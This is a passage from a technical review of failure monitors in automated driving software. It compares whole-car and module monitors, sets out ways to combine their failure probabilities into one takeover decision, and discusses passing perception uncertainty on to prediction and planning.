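| Lead time | Up to 7 s before a disengagement in Kuhn's tests | Usually starts when the module makes an error | Up to 3 s before a crash |
| Training labels | Thousands of disengagements | Labelled images or scans; some monitors need none | Simulated crashes |
| Access to internals | Sensors and motion, sometimes the planned path | The module's output, sometimes its internal values | Messages between modules |
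| Diagnosis | Almost none | Points to a module, sensor or object | A risk without a cause |
| Failures between modules | Can catch them if they resemble earlier failures | Usually misses them | Can catch them if they resemble earlier crashes |
| Transfer to another car | Similar inputs are available, but the failures may differ | Easiest if the car uses the same module and sensors | Needs compatible messages and probably new crashes |
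| Upkeep when a module changes | May need new disengagements | Can reuse the labelled data to retrain one monitor | Needs new simulated drives |

The lead times are not directly comparable. Kuhn could predict segmentation errors only half a second before they occurred, but a crash caused by such an error could come several seconds later. If the error concerns an obstacle 100 metres away, the car still has several seconds to respond when a monitor detects the error immediately. This is how the check for contradictions between sensors could give more than seven seconds' warning of the deer.

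Advani and colleagues found that access to the internal values of the planner VAD did not clearly help predict its failures. They found the same for LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from camera images. A monitor that used only the finished map predicted large errors with an area under the ROC curve of 0.825, compared with 0.780 for one that used the network's internal values and 0.811 for one that used both.

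They found that the choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. In another test of VAD, they counted a plan as a failure if it was too far from the human driver's path or introduced a collision. The planner's internal values gave an area of 0.844, better than the car's motion (0.753) or the planned path (0.815), each with the driving command. But the motion, path and command together reached 0.900. Comparing the internal values with only the motion or only the path would have made internal access look necessary. All their results come from recorded drives, in which a bad plan can't affect what happens next.

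### Crashes that a perception monitor would miss

A module monitor is weakest when the car crashes even though the module works. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examines this in DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end driving network that also outputs the objects it detects. In simulated tests with another road user on a collision course, the network had detected that road user in 95.9% of the crashes. A road user counted as detected if the network found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. With a 70% threshold, the share was still 89.3%.

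Even a perfect monitor for missed objects would therefore have failed to flag about nine in ten of these crashes. Another end-to-end network, SparseDrive, gave almost the same result (95.8%). The tests deliberately created dangerous encounters, so the share in ordinary driving could be very different.

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes a similar gap in driving models that reason about a scene before they act. The researchers placed a stationary vehicle in the car's path in 24 simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Front collisions rose from about one in four runs to four in five, even though the model could update its plan as the car approached it.

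A general safety check can miss such failures too. In *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021), openpilot detected the vehicles ahead, but its forward collision warning did not respond to any of the dangerous sensor-fusion errors the researchers found. In principle, a whole-car monitor has a better chance of catching such failures because its training labels cover every kind of failure, including those between modules. However, its inputs must still contain some sign of the problem.

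### New roads and new software

A monitor that works on familiar roads may need a new threshold elsewhere. *SRP* (2026) tests monitors that use the internal values of end-to-end driving networks. It trains the monitors on one set of simulated routes and tests them on two others without retraining, but it chooses a new threshold for each new set to limit the false positive rate to 5%. The test therefore can't show how many false alarms the original threshold would have caused on those routes. A company could set a new threshold using safe drives in the new area, which are much easier to collect than failures.

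Moving a monitor to different driving software is harder, but research on robots suggests that it is easier for monitors that don't use the software's internal values. *ReAP* (2026) predicts failures from camera images and a robot's proposed actions. It still gave useful predictions when applied to a different control network, with no change to the monitor's design and no retraining. A whole-car monitor might transfer similarly between two cars with the same inputs, but robot tasks are weak evidence about traffic.

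If engineers replace a car's detector, they can run the new one on their existing labelled images and immediately collect its errors to train a new module monitor. Old disengagements are less reusable after an update, because engineers can rerun the new software on the recorded sensor data but can't observe how the drive would have continued if the new software had chosen a different path.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes standard interfaces between driving software and its monitors. These could save engineers from rebuilding a monitor's connections after each update, but the updated module may make different mistakes. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of models that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends rechecking the connections between components after an update. It warns that a successful adaptation does not prove the system is still safe.

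### Finding the module at fault

An error in one module often makes later modules behave strangely, so a module monitor's alarm does not necessarily identify the original fault. In one real Apollo failure, the car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle that it had enough room to overtake. A filter in the prediction module had discarded the correct path for the other vehicle, so Apollo wrongly predicted that it would block the way. Staying behind was a reasonable plan given that prediction, even though the failure looked like a planning problem.

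*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HINT, a tool that investigates such failures afterwards. It aligns the modules' recorded outputs in time, finds the period in which the car crashed, broke a traffic rule or failed to complete its task, and redraws the scene from above. A language model then describes what happened.

Next, language-model agents choose a suspect module and check whether its output makes sense given its inputs, the map and the surrounding traffic. They also check whether that output explains what the later modules did. If a strange output follows from a strange input, the module probably only passed on an earlier error. HINT can then search the suspect module's source code for the bug.

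HINT identified the faulty module for eight of nine real Apollo bugs (88.9%). Without the scene description, it identified only three of the nine, and half of its attempts ran out of time. The sample is small, and five of the bugs were in planning, so choosing the planning module every time would have been correct in 56% of cases.

Zheng and colleagues also tested 63 faults they had inserted themselves. In both sets, HINT was considerably more accurate than a method that attributed failures to any module whose output broke one of that module's rules. Module monitors work in much the same way, so they may have the same weakness. Most of HINT's mistakes were confusions between neighbouring modules.

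Finding the responsible module is harder for a monitor in a moving car than for HINT, which starts with a known failure, a complete recording, the design documents and the source code. HINT also assumes that one module is mainly responsible, and its tests included no perception faults. But a monitor doesn't always need to find the original cause. If the planned path leads into another vehicle, the car should brake regardless of which module is at fault. The cause matters more when the car has to choose a specific remedy, such as relying less on the camera.

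### When each approach is better

A whole-car monitor makes the most sense for a company that already runs a large fleet with safety drivers and wants to warn a human early. It also suits end-to-end systems and suppliers who can't access the driving software. Its warning is most useful when the response, such as slowing down or alerting a remote operator, is the same whatever the cause of the failure.

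A module monitor is better when the car can correct the error itself. Kuhn tested this with a detector that combines camera images and lidar scans. For each sensor, a monitor predicted how well a detector would do with that sensor alone, and the combined detector gave more weight to the sensor with the higher predicted performance. The average overlap between predicted and true boxes rose from 78.7% to 82.3%. For lidar scans that the monitor considered difficult, it rose from 57.1% to 66.8%.

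This added only 0.06 seconds per frame and required no human, but cyclist detection became slightly worse. Kuhn's explanation is that lidar received more weight because it usually performs better overall, even though it often has few points on a small object such as a bicycle. A module monitor is also more practical for a project that has not yet recorded thousands of disengagements.

A joint monitor like FusionMonitor suits modular software that engineers can run in a realistic simulator. It can learn from simulated crashes that would be too dangerous to produce on a road, and its short lead time matters less if the car brakes automatically.

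On the street with the delivery van, a module monitor is the better choice if at least one sensor detects the pedestrian. If the van hides her completely, only a whole-car monitor is likely to make the car slow down before she steps out.

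## How can several failure probabilities be combined into one?

A car running a whole-car monitor and several module monitors at once would need a rule for turning their outputs into one decision. Kuhn proposes two rules without choosing between them. In his text, the car requests a takeover if the aggregate of the failure probabilities crosses a threshold, while in his diagram it does so if any single probability crosses the threshold. He gives no formula for the aggregation and leaves the combined framework to future work.

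The diagram has five monitors. One uses the car's sensors and motion to predict disengagements, and another uses the planned path to do the same. The others check the quality of each sensor's input, predict segmentation errors, and reclassify image regions that segmentation probably got wrong.

Suppose all five monitors output 0.2 and the threshold for calling the driver is 0.5. Each output is below the threshold, and so is their average. But if the five numbers are the probabilities of independent failures, the chance of at least one failure is 67%, so a rule based on that chance would call the driver.

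### Average, maximum and union

Suppose *n* monitors output the failure probabilities *p*(1), …, *p*(*n*). We can combine these by taking their average or their maximum. Comparing the maximum with a shared threshold is equivalent to the rule in Kuhn's diagram, because the maximum exceeds the threshold exactly when at least one of the probabilities does.

The probability that at least one failure occurs is called the probability of their union. If the failures are independent, the chance that none occurs is the product of the chances that each one doesn't, so

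*P*(union) = 1 − (1 − *p*(1)) × (1 − *p*(2)) × … × (1 − *p*(*n*)).

For five monitors at 0.2, this is 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67.

If nobody knows how the failures depend on each other, the individual probabilities still limit the answer:

max *p*(*i*) ≤ *P*(union) ≤ min(1, *p*(1) + … + *p*(*n*)).

The lower limit holds because "at least one failure" includes the most likely failure, and it is exact if the other failures happen only when that one does. The upper limit holds because the sum counts a moment with two failures twice, so it can be too high but never too low. It is exact if no two failures coincide.

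| Outputs of five monitors | Average | Maximum | Independent union | Limits under any dependence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.20 to 1.00 |
| One 0.9, four 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| All 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.096 | 0.02 to 0.10 |

In the second row, one monitor indicates a 90% chance of failure, but the four low outputs pull the average down to 22%, and a sixth low output would lower it further. The chance that at least one of several different failures occurs is at least as high as the largest individual probability. The average can never exceed that largest probability, so it is a poor estimate of this chance.

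When all the probabilities are small, as in the third row, the union calculated under independence almost equals the upper limit, so assuming independence is close to the most cautious choice. The limits alone may be enough for a decision. For example, with a threshold of 0.15, the car would not request a takeover in the third row, however the failures depend on each other.

### More monitors, more false alarms

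False alarms add up in the same way. If five independent monitors each have a false positive rate of 5%, and any one of them can trigger a request, the car will request a takeover in

1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6%

of safe moments. Without the assumption of independence, the rate lies between 5% and 25%. To keep the total at 5% with independent monitors, an engineer would have to limit each one to about 1%.

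With stricter thresholds, monitors also miss more failures, as the monitor by Cheng and colleagues did. Adding a monitor is worthwhile only if it catches more failures than the additional failures the others miss when their thresholds rise.

The car could instead wait until at least two of the five monitors raise an alarm. Under the same assumptions, the false positive rate would fall to 2.3%. But the car would then miss a failure that only one monitor can detect, such as a contradiction between camera and lidar about the pedestrian behind the delivery van.

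Kuhn's average of three whole-car classifiers has a similar effect. With a threshold of 0.5, one classifier cannot trigger an alarm alone. If it outputs 1 and the other two output 0.2, the average is 0.47. Averaging is reasonable for three classifiers that predict the same disengagement, but less so for monitors of different modules, because a working planner is no evidence that the detector is working.

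### Weighting modules by what their failures cause

The chance that some module fails is also the wrong quantity for a takeover decision, since most module failures don't endanger the drive. Each module's failure probability needs a weight, *w*(*i*), which is the probability that the whole car fails if that module does. If each module failure is an independent route to a system failure, then

*P*(system failure) = 1 − (1 − *w*(1)*p*(1)) × … × (1 − *w*(*n*)*p*(*n*)).

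The following numbers are invented.

| Module | Chance that the module fails | Chance that this makes the car fail | Contribution to the system risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Segmentation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Detection | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Planning | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 |

The unweighted union of the modules' failure probabilities is 0.162, but the system risk is only about 0.02. The planner contributes half of that risk, even though it is the least likely module to fail. The weights should also change with the scene and the car's plan, as they do in Antonante and colleagues' method.

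*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the same multiplication as a way to test driving systems before release. The expected frequency of a hazardous behaviour is the frequency of its trigger multiplied by the probability that the trigger leads to the behaviour. In one application, the trigger is a false prediction that the car is about to collide, and the hazardous behaviour is unnecessary emergency braking. If a car made two false predictions per 1,000 km and one in 50 made it brake, it would brake unnecessarily about once every 25,000 km.

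Both factors are estimates, so each has a margin of error. If an engineer calculates an upper limit for each factor with 97.5% confidence, the product of the two limits is an upper limit on the product of the factors with at least 95% confidence. This follows from the union bound, since the chance that at least one limit is wrong is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%.

In the emergency braking example, simulations showed that engineers would still need more samples to estimate the second factor from test drives with enough confidence. There is also no established way to adjust a probability for a new system if it depends on the earlier system on which engineers measured it. A weight of 0.10 for the detector may therefore be wrong after an update to the planner, even if the detector has not changed.

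The formula also leaves out system failures that occur without any module failure, such as when a completely hidden pedestrian steps out. An engineer can include them as a separate risk, *p*(0), by multiplying the product in the formula by 1 − *p*(0). If *p*(0) is 0.01 in the example above, the total rises from about 0.02 to 0.03.

Combinations of failures are harder to include. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov and colleagues assume that the driving policy fails at least as often after a perception failure as after a correct and timely detection. This dependence had little effect on their long-term crash rates because perception failures were rare. But a takeover decision concerns the present moment, and once a monitor indicates that perception has probably failed, the policy's higher failure rate matters a great deal. A fixed weight for each module would then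 underestimate the risk.

### Different events over different periods

The rules so far assume that all probabilities cover the same period, but Kuhn's whole-car monitor predicts failures up to seven seconds ahead, and his segmentation monitor predicts them at most half a second ahead.

Suppose one monitor gives a 10% chance of failure within the next second and another gives a 10% chance within seven seconds. If the risk is constant over time, the first corresponds to

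1 − 0.9^7 = 52%

over seven seconds, so the two outputs indicate very different levels of danger. The conversion is rough, because risk is rarely constant on a road. It may be concentrated in the second when the car passes the delivery van.

An engineer also cannot treat successive outputs of one monitor as separate risks, because they mostly concern the same few seconds of road. If a monitor outputs 1% ten times a second, the independent union rule would count the same danger repeatedly and reach a combined probability of about 50% after seven seconds.

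A better solution is for each monitor to predict when a failure will happen. Its output would then be a curve, *F*(*t*), that gives the probability of a failure by time *t*. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes how to combine two such curves for the same event:

*F*(combined, *t*) = *ω* × *F*(1, *t*) + (1 − *ω*) × *F*(2, *t*)

The weight *ω* reflects the relative quality of the two forecasts. Forecasters usually estimate it from past forecasts and outcomes, or set it to 0.5. If one monitor gives a 10% chance of failure within one second and 40% within three, and another gives 30% and 50%, equal weights produce combined chances of 20% and 45%. The car could use the combined curve to find the risk over whatever period it needs, such as a short one for automatic braking and a longer one for a takeover.

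Kuhn's classifiers output a single score instead of a curve, so an engineer would have to retrain them for several horizons to get one. The curves must also describe the same event, because averaging the time until a disengagement with the time until a segmentation error would not meaningfully forecast either.

### Counting the same danger twice

A whole-car monitor estimates the probability of system failures from every cause, including those that begin in a module. Suppose it gives a 30% chance of a system failure, and a module monitor gives a 20% chance of a system failure caused by the detector. The independent union is

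1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%.

The probability of a system failure already includes failures caused by the detector. If the whole-system and detector estimates are both correct and use the same information, the combined probability is therefore the whole-system estimate of 30%.

Kuhn's diagram contains several overlaps of this kind. Two of its five monitors predict the same disengagements, one from the car's sensors and motion and the other from its planned path. The part that reclassifies doubtful image regions uses the segmentation monitor to find them, so their outputs aren't independent either.

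Reclassification can also lower the risk. In Kuhn's test, it correctly classified 63% of the road users in the regions it checked. An error that the car has corrected should no longer count towards a takeover.

The module monitor may still have useful information that the whole-car monitor lacks. The 30% estimate may be far too low if the module monitor indicates that the detector has probably missed the pedestrian behind the van, or too high if it indicates that the detector is working well. Adding a monitor can never lower the union, so the union can't account for evidence that a failure is less likely. The car needs the probability of a system failure given all the monitors' outputs together.

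### Two forecasts of one failure

Averaging makes more sense when all monitors predict the same event, but it can still underestimate the risk. Suppose a failure follows 1% of all moments and two calibrated monitors both output 10%. Their average is 10%, but if they use different evidence, two warnings should indicate a higher risk than one.

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds are 1 to 99 before any warning and 1 to 9 after a single output of 10%, so each monitor's evidence multiplies the odds by 11. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both among moments that precede a failure and among those that don't, the odds after both warnings are

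(1/99) × 11 × 11 = 121/99.

This corresponds to a probability of 55%. If the second monitor adds no evidence beyond the first, the probability stays at 10%. The independent union gives 19%, which is wrong in both cases because it treats the two outputs as probabilities of two different failures.

The average is too low in the first case because each monitor's output already includes the 1% base rate, so averaging counts it twice. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) derive a more general version of this correction in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* and show that shared information reduces the correction and can reverse it.

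In one of their examples, two experts predict whether a borrower will default. Before seeing any data, both consider every possible default rate equally likely. Each then sees the outcomes of two earlier loans, one of which both see. The first expert sees two defaults and predicts a 75% chance of default. The second sees one default and predicts 50%. The average is 62.5%, but someone who saw all three loans would predict only 60%. The average is too high because the shared loan ended in a default and both experts counted it.

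Two car monitors that use the same camera can rely on overlapping evidence, so an output of 10% from each could indicate little more risk than 10% from one.

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is generally not calibrated, and proposes alternatives that transform the average. According to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), the average is underconfident by an amount that grows with the expected disagreement between the forecasts. Even if every monitor is calibrated, an engineer therefore still has to check the combined probability against recorded outcomes.

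According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), averaging can improve calibration if the individual forecasts are overconfident. The average may remain overconfident if the forecasts are too similar. Neural networks are often overconfident, which may be one reason averaging worked well for Kuhn's three classifiers. However, he measured how well the average separated failures from successes, not whether an average of 0.6 meant a 60% chance of failure.

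### When camera and lidar fail together

Independence is especially doubtful for modules that share sensors or are affected by the same weather. Suppose it rains 10% of the time, and a camera and a lidar each fail 50% of the time in rain and 5% of the time in dry weather. Within each kind of weather, their failures are independent. Overall, each sensor fails 9.5% of the time.

| | If failures were independent overall | With rain as a shared cause |
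|---|---:|---:|
| At least one sensor fails | 18.1% | 16.3% |
| Both sensors fail | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The shared cause makes it slightly less likely that at least one sensor fails, but three times as likely that both do. Assuming independence therefore slightly overstates the risk if the car needs both sensors, but greatly understates it if either sensor is enough to detect the pedestrian, because the car is then in danger only when both fail.

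Kuhn found signs of such dependence when he tested the detector that reweights camera and lidar. He used 7,481 labelled pairs of images and scans from KITTI, a public data set recorded on German roads, and kept 20% for testing.

Each sensor's monitor learned from the successes and failures of a detector that used only that sensor. A "failure" was an overlap between predicted and true boxes below the training-set average. The area under the ROC curve was 0.88 for the camera monitor and 0.66 for the lidar monitor. The monitors flagged the 284 images and 171 scans with success scores below 0.5.

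The table shows the average overlap between predicted and true boxes.

| Detector | All test data | Flagged camera images | Flagged lidar scans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Camera only | 67.6% | 16.4% | 42.5% |
| Lidar only | 73.3% | 57.8% | 43.3% |
| Both, without monitors | 78.7% | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Both, reweighted by the monitors | 82.3% | 67.2% | 66.8% |

Each sensor did worse when the monitor flagged the other one. The lidar detector's overlap fell from 73.3% to 57.8% when the monitor flagged the accompanying camera image, a relative drop of 21%. The camera detector's overlap fell from 67.6% to 42.5% when the monitor flagged the lidar scan, a relative drop of 37%. Kuhn suggests that some objects are hidden from both sensors. The figures are averages, so they do not give the probability that both sensors fail at once, which a takeover rule would need.

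The sensors still complemented each other. On flagged camera images, for instance, the lidar detector did far better than the camera detector. The reweighted detector uses this by multiplying each sensor's features, the numbers its network extracts from the image or scan, by that sensor's predicted performance:

Combined features = (*P*(camera) × *F*(camera) + *P*(lidar) × *F*(lidar)) / (*P*(camera) + *P*(lidar))

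If the predicted performance is 0.2 for the camera and 0.8 for the lidar, the camera contributes 20% of the combined features and the lidar 80%.

Kuhn also tried using the two single-sensor detectors' own confidence scores as weights. These scores predicted performance better than the trained monitors did, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.96 for the camera and 0.83 for the lidar, and they improved detection more. But the car would have to run both single-sensor detectors as well as the combined one, which took 1.07 seconds per frame, compared with 0.43 seconds with the trained monitors.

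Reweighting does not replace a takeover decision, because the formula depends only on the ratio between the two predictions. If both are 0.3, each sensor contributes half of the features, just as it would if both were 1. The detector can rely more on a good sensor when the other is bad, but reweighting doesn't help when both are bad. A takeover rule should therefore use the two predictions themselves rather than the weights computed from them.

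### Errors that last for several frames

Groß, Kläs and colleagues at the German institute Fraunhofer IESE tested several combination rules on the errors of one module over time (*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, 2023). The module was a network that classifies traffic signs. The researchers took 1,307 series of images of signs that a car was approaching and added effects such as rain, darkness, motion blur and dirt on the lens.

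The network misclassified 7.9% of the test images, which came in series of ten. A majority vote over the images seen so far in a series reduced the error rate to 5.6% on average and to 3.7% by the tenth image. The researchers then compared ways to estimate the probability that the vote was wrong.

One rule multiplies the error probabilities of all the images so far. If errors were independent, the product would be the probability that the network had misclassified every image. Three images with an error probability of 10% each would give 0.1%. Another rule takes the lowest error probability in the series, and a third takes the highest.

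The learned rule is a decision tree, a model that sorts cases into groups through a sequence of simple questions. It uses the quality of the current image and four facts about the series, including how many earlier predictions agree with the current vote and how certain those predictions were.

The table gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise). Lower is better. The calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed error rates, and the last column gives the part of this error that comes from underestimating the error rate.

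| Rule | Brier score | Calibration error | Part from overconfidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Current image only | 0.0498 | 0.0011 | 0.00004 |
| Product | 0.0490 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest probability | 0.0481 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| Highest probability | 0.0588 | 0.0100 | below 0.000001 |
| Learned rule | 0.0356 | 0.0010 | 0 |

The product of the failure probabilities was badly overconfident because the errors were not independent. If dirt on the lens hides part of a sign in one image, it probably does so in the next. The product still had a slightly better Brier score than the current image alone, so that score would not have revealed the problem. The highest probability was almost never overconfident, but it overestimated the risk so often that it had the worst Brier score. Using it in a car would cause many unnecessary interventions.

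The learned rule did best on all three measures. It achieved the same Brier score with only two of its four facts about the series: the share of predictions that agreed with the vote and their total certainty. These results are good evidence against assuming independence between successive images, but weaker evidence about different modules, because the test involved only one network. Groß and colleagues also kept most of the added effects constant within each series, which is realistic for rain or a dirty lens but builds some of the dependence into the data.

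### What a score of 0.9 means

The formulas for independent failures need real probabilities, but many monitors output scores that depend on how common failures were in their training data. Kuhn trained his whole-car classifiers on equal numbers of failure and success sequences. Failures are much rarer on the road, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of failure.

If the score is calibrated on the balanced data, an engineer can correct it with the real share of failures, *π*:

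Real odds = score / (1 − score) × *π* / (1 − *π*)

A score of 0.9 gives odds of 9 to 1 on balanced data. If failures follow 1% of real samples, the corrected odds are 9 × 1/99 = 1/11, or a failure probability of about 8%.

The right correction depends on the type of road. In Cheng and colleagues' test data, 2.7% of motorway frames and 8.7% of intersection frames fell within the three seconds before a crash. Their monitor was not trained on balanced data, but the difference shows how much the crash probability for the same score could vary between road types.

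| Score learned on balanced data | Failures in 1% of samples | Failures in 2.7% | Failures in 8.7% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.25% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 2.7% | 8.7% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 20% | 46% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 73% | 90% |

The correction greatly lowers the combined probability in the opening example. If all five scores of 0.2 came from balanced data and failures followed 1% of real samples, each score would correspond to a failure probability of 0.25%. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one would be about 1.3% instead of 67%, so a rule with a 50% threshold would not request a takeover.

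The five monitors would need different corrections. Dividing the odds from Kuhn's segmentation monitor by ten would undo the extra weight that errors had in its training. In the training data for the camera and lidar monitors, 21.5% of images and 27.1% of scans counted as failures. "Failure" there only meant below-average detection, so even a perfectly corrected output would not be the probability that the car has missed a road user.

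The correction also assumes that the successes in the training data are typical of real driving and that the score was already calibrated. If either assumption is wrong, the engineer has to compare scores with outcomes on new drives that contain failures in their natural proportion.

### Learning the combination from recorded drives

Instead of choosing a formula, an engineer can train another model to combine the monitors' outputs. This is called stacking. A simple version is logistic regression, which adds the logarithms of the odds:

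log-odds(system failure) = *b*(0) + *b*(1) × log-odds(*p*(1)) + … + *b*(*n*) × log-odds(*p*(*n*))

The model learns the numbers *b* from recorded moments labeled by whether a system failure followed. A monitor whose alarms are rarely followed by a system failure gets a small weight. A monitor that mostly repeats another may also get a small weight, which reduces double counting. The model can also lower the risk when a reliable monitor indicates that its module is working.

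The effect of shared information is easiest to calculate when all monitors are equally good and equally correlated. In one version of the model by Lichtendahl and colleagues, which transforms the probabilities in a similar way, each of the *n* forecasts then gets a weight of

1 / ((*n* − 1) × *ρ* + 1),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the information behind any two of them. For five monitors, each weight is 1 if the information is uncorrelated, one third if the correlation is 0.5, and one fifth if they all have the same information. In the last case, the combination is simply an average on the transformed scale.

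The combining model must learn from predictions on data the monitors did not see in training, because otherwise the monitors look more reliable than they are. Lichtendahl and colleagues divided their data into ten parts, trained the basic models on nine and recorded their predictions for the tenth. They repeated this for each part, then trained the combining model on the recorded predictions. In tests on about a million loans and 73,000 used cars, their method was more accurate than existing ones.

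An engineer should split driving data by whole drives instead of single frames. Two frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so a monitor trained on one has in effect been trained on the other.

Learned weights did not noticeably improve the combination of Kuhn's three whole-car classifiers. But all three were trained to predict the same disengagements, on equally balanced data, so this is only weak evidence about whether learned weights would help combine them with module monitors, whose outputs have different meanings and consequences.

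Logistic regression is also limited because it gives each monitor a fixed weight, so it can't account for a bad camera image being much more dangerous when the lidar scan is also bad. An engineer can add a term for that combination or use a more flexible model. FusionMonitor, by Cheng and colleagues, skips the module monitors and learns directly from the modules' outputs. A Bayesian network would instead explicitly represent how one module's failure affects the next.

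All these methods need recordings that contain every monitor's output at the same moments and show whether the car then failed. Kuhn's experiments did not produce such recordings, because he trained his whole-car monitor and his module monitors on separate data. None of the public data he used for the module monitors shows whether an automated car would have disengaged.

The joint recordings would need a label only for the result of each drive, not for every pixel or object. An engineer would first train the module monitors on labelled images, then run them on recordings of disengagements and give the combining model their outputs and the result of each drive. However, the monitors would have to match the modules in the test cars, because an introspective monitor learns the mistakes of one particular network.

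Engineers could include extra failures in this data, as Kuhn did, and correct the model afterwards. If half the training samples precede a failure but only 1% of samples on the road do, they would lower *b*(0) by ln(99), or about 4.6. They would still need enough examples of monitors raising alarms together. Five monitors can produce 32 combinations of alarm and no alarm, and even thousands of disengagements may include very few with both a bad camera image and a bad lidar scan.

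## Can uncertainty be passed from one module to the next?

A rule that collects alarms at the end has to determine what each alarm means for the car. The modules could do much of this themselves if each one received the previous module's uncertainty. In 2017, McAllister, Gal and colleagues proposed in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every module output a probability distribution instead of a single answer, and that the next module compute with the whole distribution. When the planner chooses a path, its estimate of the collision risk then reflects the uncertainty in perception and prediction.

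The paper's example is an oncoming car that is about to turn across the automated car's path. Perception detects the car but misses its indicator and its position in the turning lane. If perception passes on only its best guess, the prediction module has no reason to expect a turn. If perception also passes on the probabilities that the indicator is on and that the car is in the turning lane, the prediction module can calculate the chance of a turn, and the planner can slow the automated car.

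### From a doubtful label to a plan

Suppose somebody on the far side of the delivery van is moving towards the road. Only a head and one shoulder are visible, so perception outputs a 70% chance of a pedestrian and a 30% chance of a cyclist. The person is 6 metres from the car's path. The car is 25 metres away, travelling at 40 km/h, and will arrive in 2.25 seconds. All the numbers in this example are invented.

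A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 3 metres in that time and stays clear of the car. A cyclist at 4 metres per second reaches the car's path after 1.5 seconds and is still crossing it when the car arrives.

The prediction module has to keep these two paths separate. If it averaged the speeds, it would predict 2.2 metres per second, which is not how a pedestrian or a cyclist would move. That prediction would look safe because it leaves the person about a metre short of the car's path.

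The planner now compares two plans and accepts a collision probability of at most 1%.

| Plan | If a pedestrian | If a cyclist | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay at 40 km/h | 0.5% | 40% | 12.35% |
| Slow to 20 km/h | 0.1% | 2% | 0.67% |

The combined figure weights each collision probability by its label:

0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 40% = 12.35%.

If the planner received only the more likely label, it would calculate a risk of 0.5% and keep its speed, but it slows down when it receives both. An alarm collected at the end would contain only the 30% chance of a wrong label, and an engineer would have to set a separate weight for how much that error matters. When the planner receives both labels, it calculates that weight for the current scene.

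A crash in March 2018 shows the risk of software passing on one label at a time. An Uber test car killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's software predicted an object's path from its current label and recorded movement, but ignored the earlier movement whenever the label changed.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. The label then alternated between "other" and "vehicle" several times, and became "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before the impact. After each change, the software treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. The label had changed to "unknown" by 1.5 seconds before the impact,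 when the software first predicted that she would be partly in the car's path.

If the software had used probabilities instead of a single label, a change from mostly "vehicle" to mostly "bicycle" would only have shifted those probabilities, and the software would not have needed to discard her earlier movement. But it might still not have predicted that she would cross, because it was not programmed to assume that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the movement of someone it continually labelled a pedestrian. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

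### Teaching the next module to use the doubt

In 2017, McAllister and colleagues knew of no research on prediction modules that accept uncertain input. Several such modules now exist. The simplest design adds the uncertainty to the module's inputs, but *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) shows that the training objective must also change for the module to use the uncertainty properly.

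*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) describes a pedestrian's past positions as distributions instead of exact points. It separates doubt about where the pedestrian is from doubt about whether the tracker has confused one person with another. The law of total variance combines the two by adding the average variance within each possibility to the variance between the possibilities' mean positions. Suppose a tracker gives a 70% chance that the pedestrian is 2 metres from the kerb and a 30% chance that they are 4 metres away, each with a variance of 0.25 square metres. The variance between the two positions is 0.84, so the total is 1.09. Most of that total comes from doubt about which person the tracker is following, so a better position sensor alone would do little to reduce it.

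*Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021) introduces HAICU, a predictor that receives class probabilities such as the 70/30 label above. Better predictions don't necessarily lead to better driving. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on driving by pairing the same planner with HAICU and with Trajectron++, a predictor that has the same basic design but receives no class probabilities.

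For each predicted position of another vehicle, the planner draws an ellipse that should contain the vehicle's centre with a chosen probability. It enlarges this ellipse by the size of both vehicles and keeps the car outside it. The car therefore leaves more room when a prediction is more uncertain. A third predictor assumed that every vehicle would keep its speed and direction.

The drives took place in the nuPlan simulator, where other vehicles reacted to the car. The table shows nuPlan's overall driving score for predictions 3 and 8 seconds ahead, and two other results for the 8-second predictions. Progress is the distance the car covered relative to a human expert.

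| Predictor | Score, 3 s | Score, 8 s | Progress, 8 s | Time to collision, 8 s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 2.52 s |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 1.19 s |
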